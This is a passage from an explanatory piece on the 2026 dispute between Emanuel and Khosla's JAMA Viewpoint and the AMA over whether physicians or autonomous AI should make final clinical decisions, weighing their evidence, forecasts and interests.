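That same week, *JAMA* published a Viewpoint in which Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and Khosla question whether physicians should keep the final decision. Owens reports that they claim generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. Advisory Board (2026) adds that they oppose pairing physicians with AI because they believe physicians will introduce errors by wrongly overruling it. They cite a 2024 study in which AI did better alone than with doctors.

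The case against giving physicians the final decision is strongest where researchers have counted the disagreements, as in the Barrett's study, in which the AI was right far more often than the endoscopists' final diagnosis. If that pattern holds in practice, letting physicians overrule the AI leads to more mistakes. Keeping a physician in charge only so that there is someone to blame does not make patients safer.

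The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the opposite view. In its framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA says that a physician's core responsibilities, including clinical judgement and human connection, outlast changes in technology. The framework appeared within days of the Viewpoint, too soon to have been written as a reply. That summer the AMA had also adopted policies against substituting autonomous AI for physician review (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, did respond to the Viewpoint, telling Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them.

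The AMA's position has better arguments behind it than Whyte's question, which appeals to unease more than to evidence. An AI can reason correctly only from correct facts, which most tests supply in written cases. A reader's comment published with oncologist Vinay Prasad's essay on the dispute cites research by Hager on 2,400 real patients, in which models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves. In a clinic, the physician may be the only one who notices that the record is wrong. She is also answerable to the patient, who can question and sue her, whereas liability for an AI's errors remains largely unresolved.

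Much of the dispute is about the future, as Prasad complains of both sides. The table separates the forecasts from the rest.

| Claim | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks | Emanuel and Khosla | About the present; trials with real patients can test it |
| Doctors make results worse by overruling AI | Emanuel and Khosla | Observed in some experiments; a forecast for ordinary care |
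| Autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030 | Emanuel and Khosla | Forecast |
| AI threatens doctors' skills | Emanuel and Khosla | Mostly forecast, with a little early evidence |
| AI cannot replace doctors, whose core duties will stay the same | AMA | Forecast |
| A physician must direct any use of AI in care | AMA | A judgement about what is right |

The forecast for 2030 would be hard to prove wrong, since a single suitable workflow might count as "some". It also concerns when AI will be ready, not whether hospitals and regulators will let it decide alone. The AMA's forecast is similarly hard to disprove, because the association can redefine the physician's core duties as AI takes over particular tasks.

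Both sides also have interests at stake. People who profit from AI companies wrote the Viewpoint, as Prasad acknowledges, and the AMA represents the people whose work it proposes to automate. Owens reports that autonomous AI care is poised to spread quickly in Utah with little regulation, so evidence from ordinary care may come from there. That evidence will be informative only if someone records the patients' outcomes and compares them with those of similar patients treated by physicians.
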